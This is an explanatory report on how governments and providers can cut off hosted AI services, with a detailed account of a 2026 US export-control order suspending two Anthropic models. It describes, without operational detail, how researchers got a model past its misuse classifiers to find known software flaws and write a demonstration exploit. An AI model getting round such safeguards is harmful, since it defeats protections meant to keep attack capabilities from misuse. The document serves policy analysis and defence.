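# Revocable access to AI services: a means of pressure and a risk for those who depend on it

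## What does it mean that access to an AI service can be revoked, and who can revoke it?

Most organisations that use advanced artificial intelligence reach it over the internet and do not have their own copy of the system. The AI model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to write text or code or to interpret images, runs in a distant data centre. The company that runs it, the provider, receives customers' requests and sends back answers. The provider can end a customer's access, and a government with legal power over the provider can order it to do so. A cutoff is the withdrawal of a service from a customer who was using it, whether by the provider's choice or under a legal order.

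Companies were cutting off foreign customers before AI services existed. Under sanctions, which are legal bans on dealing with named people, organisations or countries, they have withdrawn design software, email and bank messaging. Working AI models were also withdrawn in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most capable models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

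A government may cut off access as coercion, to make the target change its behaviour, or as denial, to keep a capability out of its hands whatever the target decides. A cutoff is also a risk for the hospitals, utilities and armed forces that depend on the service, even if they are not the target. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes access to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, as a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw within days, even from allies.

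### Using a model and having a copy

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights, the code that combines them and enough computing power can run the model without asking permission. Some developers publish their models' weights for download, and a copy of such an open-weight model keeps working whatever the developer does later.

The developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights private and sell access to the models. In the European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), a set of questions and answers on the sanctions against Russia, officials had to define this arrangement to ban it. Under their definition, a provider hosts an already trained model, and a customer uses it without managing the model or the machines, often through an API (the connection that lets the customer's own software send requests to the model).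 The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay named after one of the two Anthropic models, describes the same arrangement from the user's side. The user sends a prompt and receives a reply, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

When a hosted AI service ends, customers keep the answers they already have but can't use the service to generate new ones. Customers who have paid to adapt a model to their own data also lose access to the adapted version if it is hosted on the provider's machines.

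Unlike a revocable AI service, ordinary software installed on a hospital's own computers keeps running after its maker stops dealing with the hospital. The hospital loses updates that repair faults, fix security holes and adapt the software to new equipment, but the harm builds up over months.

US measures against Russia cover both cloud and locally installed software, but they disrupt cloud users far more. For example, American companies may no longer sell Russian companies a cloud subscription to enterprise resource planning software, which runs a company's orders, stock and accounts, or send them a patch to fix a bug in a computer-aided design program (US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, OFAC, 2024). An engineer with the design program on a local disk can still use it with the bug unfixed, while an accountant whose planning software ran in the cloud loses access to it.

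Subscription software falls between the two. Adobe's design programs are installed on the user's computer but periodically check that the subscription is valid, so the company can disable them remotely. In October 2019, Adobe announced that it would cut off all of Venezuela to comply with a US order (Christakis, 2025, *When Governments Pull the Plug*).

### One request, and the places where it can stop

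An imaginary hospital in Belgium uses triage software in its emergency department to suggest how urgently each new patient needs a doctor. A small Belgian firm wrote the software, which relies on an American provider's hosted model. A nurse types in that a man of sixty has chest pain and is sweating. The software adds instructions to this text and sends it through the provider's API, with a secret key that identifies the paying account. The provider's server checks the key and passes the text to the model named in the request. That model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, which often belongs to a separate cloud company. A second or two later, a suggested urgency appears on the nurse's screen.

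Access is easiest to cut off at the account. The access key belongs to the software firm, so if the provider disables it, every hospital the firm serves loses triage suggestions at once. A hospital may have no contract with the provider and no one there to call.

The provider can also withdraw the model but leave the account open. This is milder because the firm can switch its program to another model, provided that model is good enough and somebody has tested it on triage, which is the slowest step.

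The cloud company can also cut off access by suspending either the provider or the software firm, whose program and patient records may sit on the same cloud. Losing the cloud therefore tends to take away much more than the AI. There are also few alternatives. Christakis puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the European cloud market at more than 72 percent.

A government or a company can apply pressure more slowly by withholding updates. If the software firm can no longer get security fixes for the components it builds on, the triage tool keeps working but becomes steadily less safe to run. Governments sometimes soften this effect. Chavez (2026) notes in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that when the US government banned the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, it let American users keep receiving updates for a time.

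Of the things an AI service depends on, chips are the furthest removed from its users. Refusing to sell a data centre new chips does not stop the ones it has, but a government can attach conditions to chips that restrict who uses them remotely. The United States did this in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going to data centres, wherever they are, that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau responsible, said the rule was meant to stop restricted customers from getting round the chip controls by renting computing in third countries.

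Replacing the American provider with a Belgian one would secure the account and perhaps the model, but leave the rest of the chain unchanged. Chavez raises this objection to European plans to solve the problem through ownership, because a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software and updates.

### Who decides

A provider can cut off a customer under its own terms of service, with no government involved. It may do so because it suspects misuse, the customer hasn't paid, or it is retiring an old model. In an example with larger stakes, Chavez describes how SpaceX limited what Ukraine could do with Starlink, the company's satellite internet service. SpaceX needed no order from Washington because it controlled the service and set the terms. A customer facing this kind of cutoff can bargain, sue or move to a competitor, and the provider can reverse the decision the same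 day.

An order from the provider's home government is harder to get round, because the provider must obey the law whatever its contracts promise. Only the government can lift the order. If the order rests on sanctions, it binds every company in that country, so customers also lose the obvious replacement suppliers. Very few governments are home to frontier AI providers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that about ninety percent of the computing power behind frontier systems is in the United States and China.

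A cutoff can also begin in a jurisdiction that is home to neither provider nor customer. In November 2018 SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between the world's banks, suspended some Iranian banks under the threat of American sanctions. The European Union, under whose law SWIFT operates, publicly expressed regret. In July 2025 EU sanctions led Microsoft, an American company, to suspend service to an Indian refiner, Nayara Energy, for some days. Christakis uses these cases to challenge the European habit of assuming that only Washington can cut off a service. The EU, the United Kingdom and India also have legal instruments that can interrupt one.

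A provider is exposed to foreign law of this kind through its staff, subsidiaries or customers abroad. It may later find a way to serve the affected customer without relying on them, by using other employees or machines. The customer therefore has some hope of regaining access, which it would not have under an order from the provider's home government. But this takes time, and the service is usually off while lawyers work on it.

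### How the law reaches a digital service

US sanctions restrict the provider of a service. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury can name a person or organisation that American companies may not do business with. It can also ban a type of service to a whole country, as it did with the Russian software measure that took effect on 12 September 2024. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, applies that ban to Americans wherever they are. An American working for a company in a third country breaks the rule by helping a Russian firm with its personnel software. OFAC also looks at who ultimately benefits. An American company may supply cloud software to a Russian firm's foreign subsidiary for the subsidiary's own use, but not if the subsidiary passes it on to the parent.

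Under the same guidance, American companies may still sell a Russian company cloud software for health records, and may still offer Russians internet access and free web-based email. US sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", and lawyers have begun to argue about whether that exemption covers an AI model or its answers.

Export controls apply to particular goods, software or technology. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can require a licence before these go to a given country, user or type of use. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose this requirement on a single company through a confidential "is informed" letter, without public rulemaking. Chavez quotes the standard licence condition that the government may revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

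Hosted AI is difficult to classify as an "export". Sending model weights abroad plainly looks like one, but until recently answering a prompt did not. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the industry has long relied. They hold that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access alongside exports, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes. Members evidently thought that BIS lacked this power. The bill was still pending when the Commerce Department sent its June 2026 order, which nonetheless treated access through an API as a "release"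 of the model.

The best argument for that reading is distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a stronger one. If a foreign laboratory can ask enough questions to copy much of what a model can do, access leaks technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with an analogy from the existing rules. The regulations count the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but they exclude machine code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the readable source code from it. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing machine code a release, it is hard to see why it should make an AI's answers one. This seems right as a reading of the rules as they stood, but it does little to help a customer, because a provider that receives such a letter obeys it first and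 leaves the argument to the courts. The November chip rule largely avoids the problem, since nobody disputes that a chip is an item.

An asset freeze can affect software as well as bank accounts, villas and yachts. When the EU lists a person or company under Regulation 269/2014, everyone under EU jurisdiction must freeze what the listed party owns and must not make "funds or economic resources" available to it, directly or indirectly. The European Commission's *Asset Freeze and Prohibition to Make Funds and Economic Resources Available* (2023) considers whether a port should refuse a listed person's yacht mooring, water and electricity. It concludes that a service, or somebody's work, can itself be an "economic resource" when it helps the listed person obtain money, goods or further services. Each operator, such as a port or, by extension, a cloud company, must determine whether its service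 does so.

Christakis writes as though this doctrine covered all services, but the condition in the text makes it narrower. Watering a yacht may earn its owner nothing, while email and office software help a company that sells fuel earn money, and an AI tool that lets a private clinic treat more paying patients arguably does the same. The freeze also extends to companies that listed people own or control, because the Commission presumes that whatever reaches the company reaches them. It adds holdings together, so two listed shareholders with 30 and 25 percent are enough. The company can rebut the presumption, case by case.

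The EU's sanctions on Russia explicitly ban AI services. The Commission's January 2026 guidance made clear that providers subject to EU law may not give the Russian government or entities established in Russia access to hosted models, or to platforms for training, adapting or running their own models. A neighbouring clause covers the rental of AI chips. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update*, the ban applies whether the customer connects through an API, a cloud platform or something similar.

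### Why providers withdraw more than the law requires

The Commission leaves the judgement about economic resources to the operator, and the operator bears the penalty for a wrong one. Breaches of EU sanctions can bring criminal penalties under national law. A provider in this position has every reason to withdraw more than the law requires, a habit known as overcompliance, and a little arithmetic shows how strong the reason is. Let *p* be the chance that continuing the service turns out to be a breach, *F* the cost of a breach to the provider in fines, legal fees and reputation, and *m* the profit from the customer during the time it takes to get a clear answer. A provider that looks only at its own balance sheet suspends the service when

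*p* × *F* > *m*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a breach would cost the provider 50 million euros and that the customer brings in 100,000 euros of profit while the lawyers work. The provider should then suspend access if the risk of a breach is above 0.2 percent. This calculation leaves out the customer's loss. A hospital's loss may be a thousand times the provider's profit, but it affects the decision only as far as the hospital can turn it into a cost for the provider, through a lawsuit, a regulator or the newspapers.

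Asking for permission does not shorten the wait much. EU authorities must decide requests case by case, and an authorisation from one member state is valid only there, so a provider that serves a customer from Ireland and the Netherlands needs two. Large providers also share code and support staff across borders, so it is hard to be sure that no European employee touches a given account. Christakis thinks this explains the Nayara suspension, because the simplest option was to stop service everywhere and resolve the questions afterwards. This is an inference from the circumstances, since no order to Microsoft has come to light and the company said only that it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. Adobe publicly followed the same course when it announced its shutdown, talked to the US government, obtained a licence within weeks and restored the service.

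A provider may withdraw a service too widely because it cannot identify which users to cut off, rather than because it is overcomplying. In June 2026, Anthropic switched its two models off for Americans as well as foreigners because it could not tell them apart at short notice, and an API key does not show its user's nationality. With more time, a provider can build nationality checks and make its next cutoff narrower.

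### Cutting off a service and reaching its data

Chavez distinguishes the "kill switch" from the "long arm" of American access to European data, two dangers that European politicians often treat as one problem. The kill switch disables a system by taking away the access or updates it needs, and its legal basis is sanctions and export controls. The long arm makes a provider hand over information. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can compel an American provider to produce data it controls abroad, and under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act they can compel it to help secretly with surveillance of foreigners outside the United States.

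If the Belgian hospital's AI service were cut off, the triage suggestions would stop and everyone in the department would know within minutes, but the patient data might still be private. After a data demand, the suggestions would continue, and a secrecy order might keep the hospital from ever learning that anyone had read its data.

Encryption with keys that only the customer holds can defeat a data demand, because the provider has nothing readable to hand over, but it does not protect against a cutoff. It is also weaker for AI than for storage, because a model has to process the nurse's note in readable form to answer it. Chavez mentions confidential computing, which shields data inside the chip while the model works on it, as a partial remedy. A copy of an open-weight model on the hospital's own machines would help against both data demands and cutoffs, but the hospital would have to run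 it itself.

### Cutoffs and outages

For the first few minutes, a cutoff may look to the user like an ordinary failure, such as a broken cable or a faulty update that crashes the provider's servers. The error code often distinguishes the two. A failing server typically returns a code in the 500s, and the usual remedy is to wait and try again. A disabled account or a forbidden customer typically gets a 401 or a 403, and trying again won't help.

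A cutoff differs from an outage because the provider could restore the service but has decided not to or is not allowed to. In an outage, the provider wants the service back as much as its customers do and has engineers working on it. How long a cutoff lasts depends on a licence, a court or a negotiation between governments, and nobody can give customers an estimate. Standard precautions against failure also don't cover cutoffs. A hospital company that pays its cloud provider for a second data centre in another city is protected against fire and flood, but if the provider closes its account, it loses access in both cities. A second supplier doesn't help if the same law binds it. Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with a Russian parent, had this problem in April 2022, when American and British sanctions on the parent led banks to block its accounts and many of its digital suppliers to stop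 supporting it. The EU had not sanctioned the bank, and it was solvent when it went bankrupt.

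## What happened when the United States cut off two AI models in June 2026?

When a provider's home government orders a cutoff, customers can do little but wait for the government to reverse it. In June 2026 a group of approved organisations waited two weeks to get back one of Anthropic's two newest models, and the public waited more than eighteen days for the other. This was the first known case of a government using export controls to cut users off from working AI models, and the cutoff ended before any court had ruled on whether the order was lawful.

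### One model in two versions

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same model, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards against misuse, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity.

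Fable 5 was the version for everyone else. Its most important extra safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it when a request or an answer looks like help with an attack. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Classifiers can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. Anthropic set Fable's to err towards blocking, so they also stopped a wide range of requests that were probably harmless. The company calls this range a safety margin, and much of the later dispute was about the significance of getting requests within it past the classifiers.

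Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes thousands of hours of testing before the launch by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff. It says none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model past its safeguards for a wide range of forbidden uses. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release.

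### From the launch to the letter, and back

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past some of the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next twenty-four hours from unnamed sources on both sides. At least five other companies also called officials. On Friday morning, officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm, according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic ninety minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it would not describe.

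Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, Washington time, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter, Anthropic needed a separate licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

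After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. It let "certain trusted partners", listed in an annex, have Mythos 5 without a licence. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick did not mention Fable, and he reserved the right to change the terms again, as the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported.

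The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June. Fable came back the next day on Anthropic's own website, coding tools and API. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait somewhat longer, and Anthropic promised only to restore their access as quickly as possible.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

The order left American citizens and lawful permanent residents free to use both models, but the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, explains that Anthropic could not tell which of its users they were. Someone who opens an account gives an email address and fills in a form that does not ask for nationality. The internet address suggests a location, but a cheap privacy service can disguise it. Even a reliable location would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners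 inside the United States, including foreign engineers in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

Sorting users by nationality was even harder with business customers, because a company's internal tool may send requests from thousands of employees through a single API key. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned clients that the restriction could apply to any program that passed prompts to the models, including automated agents. An American firm could therefore have caused a breach if one Canadian employee had used a tool connected to either model.

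Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving a few large customers that could vouch for every user, but even that would have been awkward because large American companies employ many foreigners. Lutnick's second letter had to expressly exempt the foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, remarks in passing that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did affect American customers too. But the order carried criminal penalties and took effect immediately on a Friday evening, which is enough to explain the shutdown.

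Every other Anthropic model stayed available, so most customers could step down to Opus 4.8, which Fable used as a fallback. But Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a company might first have to check the replacement against its own testing rules, its promises to customers and the regulations of its sector.

### The dispute over the bypass

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's account in a post on Saturday 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports him as saying that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from the full abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote (quoted in New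 Kerala, 2026). Sacks said that the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the control once Anthropic had repaired the flaw. Because Anthropic itself had presented Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation, he could not see how a way to get access to it could be a minor problem.

Anthropic said on the night of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It said the researchers had prompted Fable to identify a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. The statement did not mention that in one case Fable had also written code to demonstrate how a flaw could be exploited. The company disclosed this on 30 June, by which time it had run the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, at least eight including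 its own small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

Despite their tone, the two accounts agree that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable and that the company kept it running. They differ about whether officials explained the problem and about how serious it was.

On the severity, Sacks reasoned that anyone who gets past the safeguards has Mythos. In Anthropic's account, the safeguards also block a wide margin of routine defensive work, so a user who gets past them at one point is still far from the dangerous abilities. Results from weaker models are good evidence here, because anything Haiku 4.5 can do is not what makes Mythos dangerous.

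The government could fairly reply that safeguards bypassed in one way may be bypassed in others, and that Fable's safeguards restrict access to much greater capabilities than GPT-5.5's do. An administration official told Axios that other models were no threat to national security because they fell below the level Mythos had set. On that reasoning, the comparison with GPT-5.5 misses the point, since the worry is about the next bypass. Anthropic answered that no provider can prevent narrow jailbreaks. If finding one were enough to recall a model, the government would have to recall every frontier model on sale.

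Most outside commentators sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. More than eighty security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to end the restrictions, although there is no sign that most of them had seen the report. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that does such work.

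Anthropic reports that researchers at that center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the barrier that Sacks described as broken. The evidence therefore favours Anthropic on how serious the bypass was. It is harder to judge whether the company dismissed a reasonable complaint too quickly that Friday, because only the participants know what officials told it.

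### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and in the rest, Anthropic says, the answers may lack the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, whether or not anybody tries the bypass again. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, but even a small one affects many requests, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. If programmers sent Fable a million harmless requests a day and the new classifier wrongly stopped one more in every hundred, another ten thousand requests a day would go to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

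Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- Designated officials get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- The company investigates significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tells the government about them and shares the new safeguards it builds in response.
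- It sets up dedicated teams and supplies computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It works with the government and competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for testing frontier models.

It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic agreed to because of the order. It had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it describes the commitments as a mixture of that work and new proposals. *The Weekly Inference*, a column from the law firm Steptoe, treats them as conditions of Fable's return.

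Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal has four criteria: how much the jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first. Adopting the scale would therefore settle the June argument in Anthropic's favor if it came up again, which may be why the company wants it, though the criterion is sensible.

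The order barred foreigners, but none of the published changes concerns nationality. Fable came back to users worldwide with a stricter filter for everyone. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to address access by foreign nationals.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's "is informed" letter relied on two legal provisions, and each fits the case imperfectly.

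One was section 744.22 of the export regulations, in title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Bloomberg reported that the letter gave no reason for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that Lutnick had warned of this risk. Both reports could be right if Lutnick repeated the regulation's test without giving facts to show that the models met it. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the reported hacking abilities make the risk credible, but they find no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

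The other provision was section 4817 of title 50 of the United States Code, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Representative Sam Liccardo's office published, they asked whether the department had carried out the interagency consultation and public notice that this section requires. Kessler told the committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one. His answer was about letters, and it does not obviously address the members' question about how the government may declare a technology to be an emerging one.

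Even with valid authority, the department can control only exports, and this is the hardest part of the argument. The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as exporting it to their home country. But it is far from obvious that answering a prompt releases any technology.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the government might mean to control. The model's weights are the easiest to classify as technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees, including some it would need to repair the flaw. The model's answers could also count, because the regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled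 item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Mere access to the running model is the hardest to classify as technology, and it is what the order restricted.

The Harvard Law Review essay finds two faults in the theory about answers. First, Lutnick's letter named the models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build. Second, the answers to future prompts do not exist yet, so a foreign user has at most potential access to technology, and BIS itself stated in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release. Together with the department's three published opinions on cloud software, these faults make the government's position look weak on the wording of the rules.

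Rozenshtein is more generous and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. He argues that the department could defend a ban on all access as a precaution if Anthropic's filters were too poor to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on the factual one about the bypass, and the public evidence on that does not favour the government.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds that sanctions law, which the Treasury already uses to restrict cloud services to Russia, would have been an even shakier basis because it exempts informational materials. The export regulations also do not cover software that is already widely available to the public, and Anthropic could have argued that this exception applies to a model on general sale.

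### The lawsuit and the bill

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes legal software, filed a complaint against the government in the federal court in Washington on Tuesday 23 June and asked a judge to strike the order down, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The ban covered the company's staff in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claims a contractual right to use Fable, which it calls integral to building and running its platform, and argues that the order exceeds the export-control statute. It also invokes the exemption for informational materials.

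The government lifted the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on it by early December 2026. The case may never produce a ruling, because American federal courts decide only live disputes and the government can argue that there is nothing left to strike down. Legion can reply that the government remains free to send the same letter again, and courts sometimes let a case continue for that reason. Kessler gave that argument some support in July when he told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

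Congress could settle the question by statute, and the Remote Access Security Act at first appears to be the way to do it. The House passed the bill in January. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as waiting in the Senate's banking committee, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress on 30 July. There is no sign of a Senate vote since.

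The bill's sponsors were more concerned with rented chips than with models, because they were responding to Chinese companies that use American AI chips through foreign data centres. The House version would give BIS power over remote access to controlled "items", a word that might cover models. The Senate version, S. 3519, is about cloud infrastructure, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calls that version's definition too narrow even for that purpose. If the Senate version became law as it stands, lawyers could still argue about whether a prompt is an export. The department issued its November rule on the remote use of chips without waiting for either version, and that rule does not cover access to models.

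### Who lost access, and for how long

The documented losses are fairly few.

| Who | What they lost | When it came back | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Fable 5 users, Americans included | Fable 5 | 1 July on Anthropic's own platforms, later through other companies' clouds | Anthropic |
| Organisations in the annex to the second letter | Mythos 5 | From 26 June | Semafor, Mayer Brown |
| Other Mythos 5 partners | Mythos 5 | After 30 June, on no announced date | Anthropic |
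| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Mythos 5 from 26 June, Fable 5 from 30 June | Reddie, Anthropic |
| Legion LegalTech | Fable 5, for its platform and its staff | 1 July | Its own complaint, in MLex |

The number of people in the first row is unknown. Anthropic wrote of a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but that must be the number who could have used Fable, which had been on sale for three days. About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia, had access to Mythos, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). That figure counts every firm in Project Glasswing in early June. Many had used an earlier version since April, but only a small number had received Mythos 5. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

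Broader claims of harm lacked specific examples. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies "whose cyber capabilities were stunted by the loss" but named none. The four House members wrote that businesses and public agencies had come to rely on frontier models in healthcare, defence and critical infrastructure. That is true of frontier models in general, but the members named no organisation that this order had harmed. Greenberg Traurig's warning about interrupted services was a prediction rather than a report of harm.

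The harm was small probably mainly because Fable had been available for only three days. Hardly anyone can build an essential process around a model in that time, and Opus 4.8 was still available. An order against a model that hospitals or cyber defenders had used for a year would be a much harder test of how well they could work without it.

### What the order was for

Lutnick said the order was meant to keep the models away from the military intelligence services of China, Russia and similar countries. It was poorly suited to that purpose. Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so the people who newly lost access were mainly Americans, allies and foreigners living in the United States. A Chinese intelligence officer could have got the help described in Amazon's report from Kimi. The order makes more sense for that purpose if officials feared that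 agents were getting around Anthropic's blocks from third countries, but nobody in the government has produced evidence of this.

Some observers suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the June order by writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that in late August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the measures were illegal and that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. The ruling does not cover the Commerce Department's letter. Some facts weigh against the suspicion of retaliation. The complaint came from one of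 Anthropic's biggest investors, and officials first spent a morning trying to get the model withdrawn without an order. They also asked OpenAI, which was on good terms with the Pentagon, to limit the release of its next model. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, could not work out the motive, according to Steptoe.

A third story is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions this as something people say, and nothing public confirms it.

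The explanation that fits best is that the government was coercing Anthropic itself. Sacks practically said so when he wrote that the government wanted a repair and would lift the control once it had one, and officials told the company the same thing in the talks. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing only weeks before, so every day without its best product was expensive, and within eighteen days it had built the filter and made its commitments. On this reading, the rule was about foreigners simply because export controls apply to foreigners, and export controls were available and quick. No American statute lets the government order a company to withdraw an unsafe AI model, and the president's executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as the R Street Institute points out.

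Foreign users were then bystanders to a dispute between an American company and its government. Froman compares the power the order demonstrated to China's hold over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. He expects some countries to prefer weaker models that they control, a choice European governments were already weighing. American developers also took note, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House." On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had requested this without having to send a letter.

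## When does the power to cut off a service give real leverage?

The June 2026 order did much to change Anthropic's behaviour but little to keep Chinese intelligence officers from getting hacking help. Judging a cutoff requires knowing whether the government's aim was coercion, denial, punishment or recall.

A punitive cutoff penalizes the target for something it has already done. A recall takes a product off the market because it seems dangerous, as when a regulator pulls a car with faulty brakes, not because of a dispute with customers.

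| Aim | The cutoff succeeds if | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The target changes its behaviour because of the cutoff | The target concedes |
| Denial | The target cannot do the thing without the service | The target finds a substitute, or the capability stops mattering |
| Punishment | The target bears a cost for what it did | The government decides the target has paid enough |
| Recall | The product does less harm while it is off the market | The maker repairs it |

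Coercing a target and denying it a capability are conflicting aims. Coercion requires an offer to restore the service, which a government can't honestly make if it thinks the target must never have the capability. Coercion also requires telling the target what is demanded, while denial works better without warning, because a customer who expects to lose a model will rush to use it or set up a substitute.

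Chavez sees the June order as more like a general product recall than a cutoff aimed at one country. As a recall, it achieved little, because weaker models that could do the same tasks stayed on sale.

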